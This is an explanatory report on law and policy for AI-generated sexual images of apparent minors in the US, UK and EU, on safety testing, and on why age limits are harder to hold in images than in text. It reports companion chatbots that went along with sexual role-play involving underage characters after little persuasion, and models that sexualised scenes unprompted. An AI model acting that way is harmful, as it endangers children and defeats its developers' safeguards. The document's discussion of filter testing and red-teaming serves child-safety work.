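Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. It replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", so the definition of child pornography now includes a computer-generated image that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor. The definition excludes drawings and cartoons. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make the picture. The maker of the picture in the example could try this defence, although it is unclear how it applies when the model was trained on photographs of real children.

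The PROTECT Act also created a separate offence, section 1466A, for obscene images of minors. It covers a "visual depiction of any kind", including drawings, and the minor does not have to exist. Jurors must still decide whether an invented figure is a minor, often with little evidence except how old it looks. US law therefore still relies on judgements of apparent age, but it now also requires the picture to be obscene. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant acted knowingly, so the offence is poorly suited to a company whose generator accidentally produced one youthful-looking figure.

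Prosecutors have used section 1466A against both drawings and generated images. In the Eighth Circuit case *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images argued that they showed no real children. The court replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, stressing that it involved a cartoon with no real or real-looking person (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). In June 2026, a jury convicted a man who had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as minors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man*. The law applied because the images showed the women as minors, whatever their real ages.

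The *Anderegg* ruling of 25 August 2026 limits the offence. Prosecutors say Steven Anderegg made obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion and sent some to a minor. They concede the images don't depict any actual child. The appeal concerned only the charge of possession at home.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it made an exception for images of real children, to protect the victims. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Stanley* rather than *Osborne* because Anderegg's images had no such victims. It found that the government was repeating arguments the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The judges had "some misgivings" about the result but considered themselves bound by precedent.

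*Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, by the child-protection group PACT, states the result accurately in its title, but the ruling is narrow. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it does not protect a company that makes obscene pictures on its own computers and sends them to customers.

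### The impression test in the United Kingdom

British law has no such obscenity requirement for photorealistic images. The *Protection of Children Act 1978* criminalises making an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made, so the term covers most realistic generated pictures.

The *Protection of Children Act 1978* treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it conveys that impression, or if the "predominant impression" is of a child even though "some of the physical characteristics shown are those of an adult". This covers generated figures with a young face on an adult body. Asking for a 25-year-old in the prompt doesn't change the impression, and nobody has to prove that the child exists.

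The person's real age still matters for an ordinary photograph, so a photograph of a 22-year-old who looks 16 doesn't show a child. But if a generator draws a figure with the same face and body, the picture may be illegal.

The impression test doesn't settle cases in which viewers disagree, such as when a quarter of them would take a figure for a minor. A jury or magistrate has to form an impression of the picture, and a company has to guess that impression in advance.

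Drawings must meet stricter conditions to be illegal. The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* makes it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. The image must be pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal. It must also show certain kinds of explicit content and be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The same impression test applies, and the Act expressly includes imaginary children. An indecent picture that would be illegal if it looked like a photograph may therefore be legal as a cartoon, so a moderator who decides whether an image is photorealistic is also deciding which law applies.

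The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has since created two offences that bear on generated images, though neither was in force on 25 August 2026. The first makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The term covers a program, electronic information or a service made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland those images include prohibited drawings, but in Scotland they are limited to photographs and pseudo-photographs.

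According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence won't criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. The wording of the offence mostly supports this, since a developer of an ordinary explicit mode hasn't made it for creating abuse images. People who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they were supplying also have a defence, but a site that keeps offering a model after learning that someone adapted it for abuse could hardly use it.

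The second offence concerns realistic pornography in which someone "is, or is pretending to be, under 16". The test is what a reasonable person would think from the image and any sound or information that accompanies it, so a caption can count against whoever possesses the picture. One defence allows people who took part in the act to show that nobody was under 16, but it can't be used for a generated picture because nobody took part.

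### The EU's exception for real adults

The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse sets minimum rules for member states' criminal laws. Its definition of child pornography includes sexual material showing "any person appearing to be a child", as well as realistic images of a child. Member states may exempt material in the first group if the person was in fact 18 or older when depicted.

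With a photograph, this exception protects adults who look young, but an invented figure has no actual age. A customer's request for a 25-year-old shows only what the customer wanted. The result is similar to that in Britain. In countries that use the exception, a young-looking adult may appear in pornography, but the exception doesn't cover a generated figure who looks the same.

Although the directive predates today's image generators, its category of realistic images already covers more than photographs. One could still ask whether an invented figure is a "person" or a "child", but the European Union law that amended the AI Act in 2026 leaves little doubt that synthetic images are meant to be included. Its preamble describes child sexual abuse material as "including wholly or partially synthetic material".

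The directive also lets member states exempt someone who makes realistic images and keeps them solely for private use. The exemption applies only if the maker used no pornographic material of real or apparent children and there is no risk that the images will spread. A commercial service that delivers pictures to its customers would have trouble meeting those conditions.

### The prohibition of December 2026

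Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists the practices the Act prohibits. After the Grok scandal, lawmakers added sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material to the list. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 16 June 2026 as the date of the vote and 2 December as the start of the prohibition.

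The ban on sexual deepfakes protects only an "identifiable natural person", so it doesn't apply to invented figures. The ban on abuse material has no such limit and covers any AI system that "generates or manipulates material or performance" of the kinds defined in the 2011 directive. It forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system, except where national law provides a "without right" defence. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that countries can use this defence for medical, scientific and similar purposes.

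A further paragraph narrows those words, which taken alone might outlaw every image generator, because no developer can prove that a model will never produce a forbidden picture. A provider, the company that offers the system, breaks the rule in only two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make such material. The second is when the material is both "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. The provider must also be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

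The preamble lists measures a provider could take, including cleaning data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, limiting use, and detecting abusive accounts. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The law doesn't set a maximum error rate.

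It also leaves explicit modes legal. The preamble states that the deepfake ban doesn't affect nude pictures of people who aren't identifiable. But a provider that offers such a mode will struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee youthful-looking figures, since generators tend to draw young adults and age filters are known to make mistakes. The law's test for foreseeability also mentions a system's "user-facing functionalities", which seem to include a button for nudity.

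It is harder to say whether the outcome is also "reproducible". In the calculation based on OpenAI's 4o classifier, about one delivered picture in 2,600 showed someone who looked under 18, so a tester who made roughly 7,800 pictures would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A provider might call that a rare accident, while a regulator might reply that anyone who makes enough pictures can repeat it, and that a large service delivers 7,800 very quickly. The regulator's reading seems closer to the law's purpose, but no court has yet ruled on what the word means.

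The provider would then have to defend its filters. Because its measures must "demonstrably" work, it would need test results for the nude images its own generator makes. Published error rates such as OpenAI's would probably not be enough. The provider would probably also have to explain why it hadn't made the people in its images look clearly older.

*Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, likewise warns that the ban covers general-purpose generators that lack reasonable safeguards. It lists filtering training data and running classifiers on prompts and outputs among the priorities. A company that breaks an Article 5 prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

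A customer breaches the AI Act's prohibition only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, and the preamble expressly excludes accidents. A customer who asked for a 25-year-old and got an image of someone who looks under 18 has therefore not breached it, though the provider may have. If the customer keeps the image, they could still face charges under national criminal law.

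Open-weight models were the most disputed case. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written in April before lawmakers agreed the final text, AlgorithmWatch warned that a ban could go too far. It wanted to protect open-source providers who take reasonable precautions from liability for other people's misuse. The final text partly does this by taking account of how a developer released the system and by excluding outcomes that need significant technical modification. Retraining a model on new pictures might well count as significant, but leaving out a separate safety checker probably doesn't because it takes little effort, so a developer who relied on one would be in a weak position.

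### When a safety test is a crime

To show that its filters work, a company has to try to make them fail. But the 1978 Act has no general exemption for safety research, so a British tester who gets a model to produce an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child may have committed the offence of making one. Creţu and colleagues avoided this problem by using glasses as a stand-in in their tests, but a company that wants to know its own system's failure rate needs a stand-in closer to the illegal material.

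The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing whether a technology can create illegal images, or exposed to significant legal risk if they do. As a result, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a repair worked. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations that provide a defence for people whom the government has authorised to run these tests. The defence can also cover sexual deepfakes and extreme pornography.

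According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF. The regulations can set conditions and fees for an authorisation, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities wanted the defence to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too.

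The power to make these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect any tester by itself. Both houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations, and the government then has to authorise each tester. The Act permits testing but doesn't require it, so a company that would rather not know its failure rate can choose not to apply. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought the plan didn't go far enough.

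The strict conditions make sense because testing produces illegal pictures that someone has to store, view and destroy. Broad permission would also give offenders an excuse. But if only a few organisations get authorisation, a small company with an explicit mode may still be unable to test its filters. The government could reduce that problem by letting an authorised charity run the tests and give companies only the error rates.

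Under its new prohibition, the EU expects companies to demonstrate that their safeguards work, and the preamble recognises deliberate attempts to defeat those safeguards as a legitimate use. But the legal protection for such testing comes from the "without right" defence, which depends on national law, so a test that is lawful in one member state might be an offence in another.

In the United States, a tester who knowingly produces an obscene image of an invented minor could violate section 1466A, and the protection for possession at home doesn't cover production. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill that Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025, would limit the liability of developers who follow voluntary guidelines for finding known abuse images in training data. That would help with datasets like LAION-5B, but the bill doesn't address the images a model might produce during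 a test, which is the problem Britain is trying to solve.

### Free expression and the protection of children

Critics object that laws based on apparent age, such as the British ban on prohibited images, can punish someone for a picture that harmed nobody. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Justifications*, a thesis on that ban, Jenkins notes that during the consultation the government acknowledged it had no research showing actual harm from images of imaginary children, only potential harm. Appearance is also an uncertain basis for a crime, since even doctors can't reliably tell 17 from 19. An artist who draws young adults can't know how old a jury will think the figures look, and may avoid lawful work to be safe.

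Supporters reply that indirect harm can justify a ban. Liu argues in a law review article that the Supreme Court should have treated preventing such harm as a compelling interest in its 2002 decision. According to the British government's factsheet, offenders use generated images to groom and blackmail children, the images normalise abuse, and their volume may make it harder to identify real victims.

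The evidence for these harms is uneven. The judges in *Anderegg* looked at research on whether such images lead people to commit abuse and found it inconclusive. A US Sentencing Commission study found that 43.9% of people convicted of possessing child pornography had also engaged in "aggravating conduct", but this included conduct before the offence, so the figure doesn't show that the images caused the conduct. In an earlier report, the commission said most research did not find that viewing such images causes sex offences in the absence of other risk factors.

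The argument for restricting generated images because they hinder investigations is stronger than it was in 2002. Justice Thomas wrote then that if technology ever prevented prosecutors from proving that images showed real children, the government might have a compelling interest in restricting some lawful images too. In *Anderegg*, two of the three judges cited experts who think technology may have reached that point, and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. This argument applies to photorealistic pictures, but it is no reason to ban a cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph.

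The same two judges raised a point that the Court could not have considered in 2002. Some generators were trained on real abuse images, so demand for generated pictures might create demand for real ones to train on. LAION-5B is weak evidence for this because its abuse images were scraped indiscriminately. The British factsheet is better evidence, since it describes offenders who train models on abuse imagery or on one child's likeness and sell the results, and a web page linking to models that featured 128 named victims. The 2002 ruling assumed that virtual images involve no real children, which is false for these models.

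All of this applies less strongly to an invented woman who was supposed to look 25 but came out looking 16, because nobody used a real child's likeness or wanted the picture. A law that imprisons people for such an accident would be hard to defend, so the knowledge requirement in American law and the EU's exclusion of accidental generation are sensible.

The free-expression objection is weaker against a company's own filter. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a private company may refuse to make any picture. A company can also justify a much wider safety margin than a criminal court can, because a wrong refusal only leaves a customer without one picture, while a wrong conviction may send a defendant to prison.

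## Why the limit is harder to hold in images than in text

A company can also allow sexual content in writing while refusing it in pictures. OpenAI planned to do this with ChatGPT but shelved the plan in March 2026.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In February 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules for how its models should behave to allow erotica in appropriate contexts (Fortune, 2025). Only sexual content involving minors remained forbidden in every context, according to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. ChatGPT still restricted erotica. That October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "erotica for verified adults" in a post quoted in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* (Tangermann). *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes his defiant reply to the criticism that followed.

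Altman first expected to launch the mode in December 2025. That month he told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's core features until the first quarter of 2026, according to Shrivastava in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again without giving a date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quoted a spokesperson as saying that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. Malay Mail's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot amid rising safety and reputational concerns* (2026) reported that the company first wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch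 date. By early December there was no sign of a launch.

Adult mode would have been limited to text, with erotic images, voice and video still blocked, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. A spokeswoman described the planned content as smut rather than pornography, but the article gives no reason from OpenAI for leaving pictures out. Tangermann thought the restriction was meant to avoid the fake nudes of real people that were troubling xAI. Punto Informatico's *Modalità adulti di ChatGPT* notes that Britain's Online Safety Act requires age checks on users for pornographic images but not for written erotica. Both explanations are plausible, but neither concerns how old an invented figure looks, so the restriction is only weak evidence that OpenAI thought it couldn't manage that problem.

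The Journal reported that even in text, OpenAI had struggled to permit erotica while blocking scenes of child sexual abuse. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback*, which relies on the Financial Times, adds that the company had trouble filtering illegal and harmful material from its training data.

Other objections concerned the ages of users, not characters. At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million children. The abuse images that Grok had produced also alarmed investors, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Grok's failures with images thus helped to end OpenAI's plan for text.

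### The same character in words and in a picture

Suppose a user asks both a chatbot and an image generator to portray a 25-year-old paramedic coming off a night shift. The chatbot writes that Marta is 25, has worked on ambulances for three years and is too tired to cook. The finished story includes her age and facts that fit it. If a later paragraph has her sitting her school-leaving exams next spring, a reader or a program can spot the contradiction, and the chatbot can rewrite the paragraph.

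The image generator draws a woman in uniform on a bench. The number 25 may have influenced the drawing but doesn't appear in it. The uniform suggests she is an adult. In an explicit mode the uniform would probably be gone, leaving the face and body as the main evidence of her age.

A character in a story normally has whatever age the author gives her, because readers can't see her and usually have little evidence against it. Viewers of a picture can judge for themselves how old she looks, so a caption giving her age as 25 won't persuade anyone if she looks 14. Even in text, a stated age of 25 is not enough to make her an adult if the writer describes her as a child throughout.

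Writers can also leave out physical detail. The story about Marta works without describing her face or build. An image generator has to give her both, and each affects how old she looks. It could show her from behind or in silhouette, but her proportions would still be visible, and hiding her face would remove the best evidence of her age.

If a story never mentions a character's age, a moderator may be unable to confirm that she is an adult. But a company can require that every character in a sexual scene has a stated adult age and that nothing in the story contradicts it. Software can easily check for the stated age, and a good language model can try to check for contradictions. The closest equivalent for images is to require every figure to look clearly adult, which brings back the problem of judging apparent age.

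In a story, a woman of 25 becomes a girl of 17 only if the text gives a different age or a detail that implies one. Apparent age in an image changes gradually, and slightly rounder cheeks or softer light might take off a year or two. In the simple model of how viewers judge age, the share who would take a figure for a minor rises from about 1% at an average apparent age of 25 to 9% at 22 and half at 18. No single change along the way makes the woman a child, so wherever a company puts its cut-off, some pictures just above it will look almost the same as some just below.

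Text can also be ambiguous about age. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of the chatbot site Character.AI, warns that enforcement may miss "child-coded" chatbots, presumably characters with childlike traits, whatever age their profiles give. A moderator has to judge such a character from an overall impression, much as with a picture. But a writer has to add those traits, whereas every picture of a person gives some impression of age.

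People also share pictures without the prompts that produced them, although viewers and a British court would judge a picture by its appearance even if they had the prompt. Stories can lose their context too, such as when someone copies one paragraph and leaves out the one that gives the character's age. But a realistic picture may lead the police to search for a child who doesn't exist, which a paragraph of fiction is unlikely to do.

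### Thinking before writing or drawing

Many current language models can reason about a request before they answer it. A model asked for a story about Marta can first set her age at 25, establish that she rents a flat and finished her training three years ago, and then write scenes that fit. If a request gives a character's age as 25 but places her in a secondary-school class, the model can also detect the inconsistency and either ask the user to clarify or refuse.

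A basic diffusion model has no comparable step. It removes noise without checking how old the figure looks. Her apparent age results from thousands of small adjustments to the picture, some of which affect her jaw, her skin or the light on her face.

A company can use a language model to plan the picture, as OpenAI does when ChatGPT's chat model reads a request before passing it to the image generator. But the plan is in words, and a generator may only loosely match the requested age, as Novikov and colleagues found for faces of people in their twenties.

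This disadvantage comes from how developers have built image generators, not from pictures themselves. A human illustrator can decide how old a character should look, sketch her, see that she looks too young and redraw her face, and an image system could do the same.

### Ages that change during a story

Text models can also produce sexual content that nobody asked for. In early 2021 OpenAI's executives noticed that much of the traffic from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the company's models, was sexual. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the game sometimes introduced violent sexual themes unprompted, or made a mild scene much more explicit. On an early OpenAI interface for developers, a model sometimes sexualised an ordinary scene between a father and his daughter. OpenAI found that some material on its platform involved child exploitation and removed AI Dungeon.

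OpenAI banned all erotica in late 2021, when its moderation tools were too crude to separate the erotica it was willing to allow from descriptions involving minors. Banning nudity simplifies a company's image checks in the same way.

Those models were primitive by today's standards, but long role-play still gives a chatbot many chances to make a mistake. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of adding a detail that implies an adult character is under 18, the chance of this happening at least once is about 0.5% over five replies and 18% over 200. A language model also reads the earlier conversation before writing each reply, so a mistaken detail can influence all the later ones. An image generator that starts afresh for each picture doesn't carry errors forward.

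Some companion chatbots also give way under pressure. In tests for Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*, they repeatedly hesitated over sexual role-play involving underage boys but went along with it after very little persuasion. Their hesitation suggests that they had already detected the problem, so better age recognition would not have stopped them from continuing.

Users also create characters who are openly minors. *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a report for the research company Graphika, examined the communities behind harmful chatbots. Graphika's infographic about the report puts the number of chatbots labelled as sexualised minor personas at more than 10,000. Apparent age has little to do with these cases. A site that leaves such a character online has failed to enforce a rule that its moderators could apply by reading the label or description.

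Text can also cause a harm that has no close equivalent in pictures of invented people. A chatbot could write messages that an adult might use to groom a real child, and a check that looked only at the ages of characters would miss them. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle child-safety risks, therefore instructs its grading program to disregard a fictional setting if the answer would work as a tool for exploitation.

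OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that users have also uploaded real abuse images and asked ChatGPT to describe them, or used such images in role-play. The company relies partly on image checks to stop this, so a product that produces only text still needs to check the images users upload.

### What companion chatbots check

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* shows how unevenly such services protect against these failures. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required four companies to describe their safeguards between July and September 2025. Character.AI filtered out sexual content, while the terms or policies of the other three mentioned adult material. The regulator asked, among other things, what share of each company's models had tools to prevent new child sexual exploitation material.

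| Service | Models with no check on prompts | Models with no check on outputs | Confirmed user reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 0% | 0% | 1,527 |
| Chai | 22% | 11% | 8 |
| Chub AI | 44% | 89% | 47 |
| Nomi | 33% | 50% | 2 |

eSafety considered an output check unnecessary for 11% of Chub AI's models, but the service had no such check on the rest. It screened prompts for this material using a list of forbidden words and phrases. A list can catch an explicit reference to a child, but it can't compare a character's stated age with the rest of her story.

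Character.AI had the most complete checks but also by far the most confirmed reports. It was by far the largest of the four companies and had 37 people working on safety, while Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how many people use a service and who is available to confirm complaints. All 47 of Chub AI's reports concerned drawings. Outsiders can see drawings in a public gallery but usually can't read private conversations, so failures in text may be underreported.

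eSafety did not test the companies' answers, and its percentages combine text models with image and video models. Chub AI had no error rates for its tools, and Nomi no longer recorded them. The figures show that some services with adult content had basic gaps in their safeguards. They can't show whether those services failed more often in text or in images.

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) tested 16 AI character sites. The researchers put 5,000 questions to 100 popular characters on each site, then put the same questions to 100 randomly chosen characters. A grading program rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or higher counted as unsafe. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ordinary language models. The researchers did not count unsafe answers to questions about adult content if the character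 was allowed to produce it.

The study's questions covered 16 kinds of harm, from fraud to defamation, and the main results don't report content about minors separately. Wei and colleagues started a new chat for each question, so they didn't measure how characters change over a long role-play. But the study suggests that companies often weaken a language model's general safeguards when they adapt it to stay in character and speak more freely. A model that could reason well about a character's age may do so less reliably after such training.

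The evidence on chatbots therefore doesn't establish that text is safe. There also doesn't seem to be a published test that sends the same requests for adult characters to a text system and an image system and compares how often each produces someone who seems under 18. The argument that the limit is harder to hold in images rests mainly on the information available to a checker.

### Checking a finished picture and an unfinished conversation

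Images have one clear advantage over text, which is that a company can check a whole picture before showing it to the user. A conversation isn't finished until the user stops, and each message may look innocent without the ones before it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* also points out that nobody can review sexual content in advance when a user and a model write it together.

A company can briefly hold back each reply to check it, but the checker needs information from earlier in the conversation to detect that a character who is now 25 was at school 150 replies ago. If a conversation has 200 replies of 150 words each, and the checker processes all the previous replies each time, it will have processed about three million words by the end. Keeping a short record of each character's age, job and schooling, and comparing every new reply with that, would take less processing.

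OpenAI uses classifiers that take context into account, and human experts review what the classifiers flag. Its warnings in ChatGPT can stop a story partway, but the user may already have read several unacceptable replies. A successful check on an image prevents the user from seeing any of it.

A checker that can see the whole picture may still be unable to tell how old the figure is. Looking for longer doesn't settle it, whereas rereading a conversation may uncover a forgotten line that settles a character's age. This may be one reason OpenAI's free moderation tool checks for sexual content involving minors only in text. Another possible reason is that lawful test images are hard to obtain.

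Researchers can test text more openly than images. Wei and colleagues published their questions and the characters' answers, and *CAREBench* includes the instructions for its grading program. Nobody could lawfully publish an equivalent collection of the pictures of minors that generators produce when their safeguards fail. The US definition of CSAM covers only visual depictions, so testers there who work with text usually face less legal risk, although obscenity law can still apply. But eSafety notes that Australian law counts text as well as images as child sexual exploitation material. The difference in testing comes from legislation, so Britain's planned authorisations for testers could reduce it.

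### Image systems that reason

An image system could work the way a human illustrator does. A reasoning model would plan a figure who looks about 30, have the generator draw her, and estimate her apparent age from the result. If she looked too young, the generator would draw another picture, and the user would see only one that had passed the check.

General-purpose models can already estimate apparent age, and OpenAI's reasoning model already checks finished images. In testing, the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 produced far fewer forbidden pictures, but the results don't separate age-related violations from others, so they don't show how much planning helps with figures who look young.

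Redrawing would make caution much cheaper. Suppose an age filter wrongly blocks 21% of adults and misses 3% of youthful-looking figures, roughly as OpenAI's 4o classifier did. If the system can draw up to three pictures for each request, and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects three adult figures in a row is

0.21³ ≈ 0.009

With redrawing, the customer would get a refusal less than 1% of the time instead of 21%. If every drawing is equally likely to show someone who looks under 18, redrawing doesn't change the share of delivered pictures that do. But it would let the company use a stricter cut-off, because a wrong rejection would take a few more seconds of computing instead of disappointing a customer.

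Planning an older figure from the start would also help. In the simple model, a figure of 22 passes a cut-off of 25 only 16% of the time, so the system would need about six drawings on average, while a figure of 30 passes 95% of the time. A system that checks its own images can also correct for a generator that doesn't follow the requested age closely, which a hidden change to the prompt can't do.

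However, some requests may produce a youthful-looking figure every time, perhaps because of the drawing style, and each redraw gives the filter another chance to miss it. If a filter misses 3% of such figures, the chance that one gets through is 3% with one attempt, 8.7% with three and 46% with 20. A company would have to limit the number of attempts and treat repeated rejections as a reason to refuse the request.

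The planner and the checker might also make the same mistakes. If both learned from similar pictures that a particular face belongs to a woman of 25, the checker would repeat the planner's error. Using separately trained models might reduce this problem. On an open-weight system, a user could also leave out both the planner and the checker.

Better reasoning would also improve text systems. A model that reliably keeps track of a character's age over 200 replies would prevent much of the drift that makes long role-play risky. Image systems could therefore become much safer and still be less safe than text systems.

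### What better models would leave unsolved

A perfect checker for text would read an entire conversation and detect every contradiction in a character's age, while a perfect checker for images would predict exactly how old a large group of viewers would think a figure looks.

In text, a character's stated age can settle most cases. If a story says Marta is 25 and nothing in it suggests otherwise, she is an adult, and there is no more accurate answer. Deliberately childlike characters with an adult age would still require judgement, but a company could ban them without affecting most stories about young adults. Stories today still contradict the stated age or drift from it because models are imperfect and companies don't check enough.

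Viewers would still disagree about how old some figures look, even with the second checker. It might correctly predict that one in ten viewers would take a figure for a minor, but the company would still have to decide whether to deliver the picture. This difficulty is inherent in images because a picture has to show a body, the requested age doesn't settle how old that body looks, and looks change gradually from child to adult. By contrast, engineers can add the missing planning step, and legislators can change the limits on testing.

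A company can still hold the limit in images if it accepts a wide enough margin, such as rejecting every figure whose average apparent age is below 25. That margin would exclude nearly all figures who look 19, although 19-year-olds are adults. A text service could allow a 19-year-old character by stating her age and keeping the rest of the story consistent with it.
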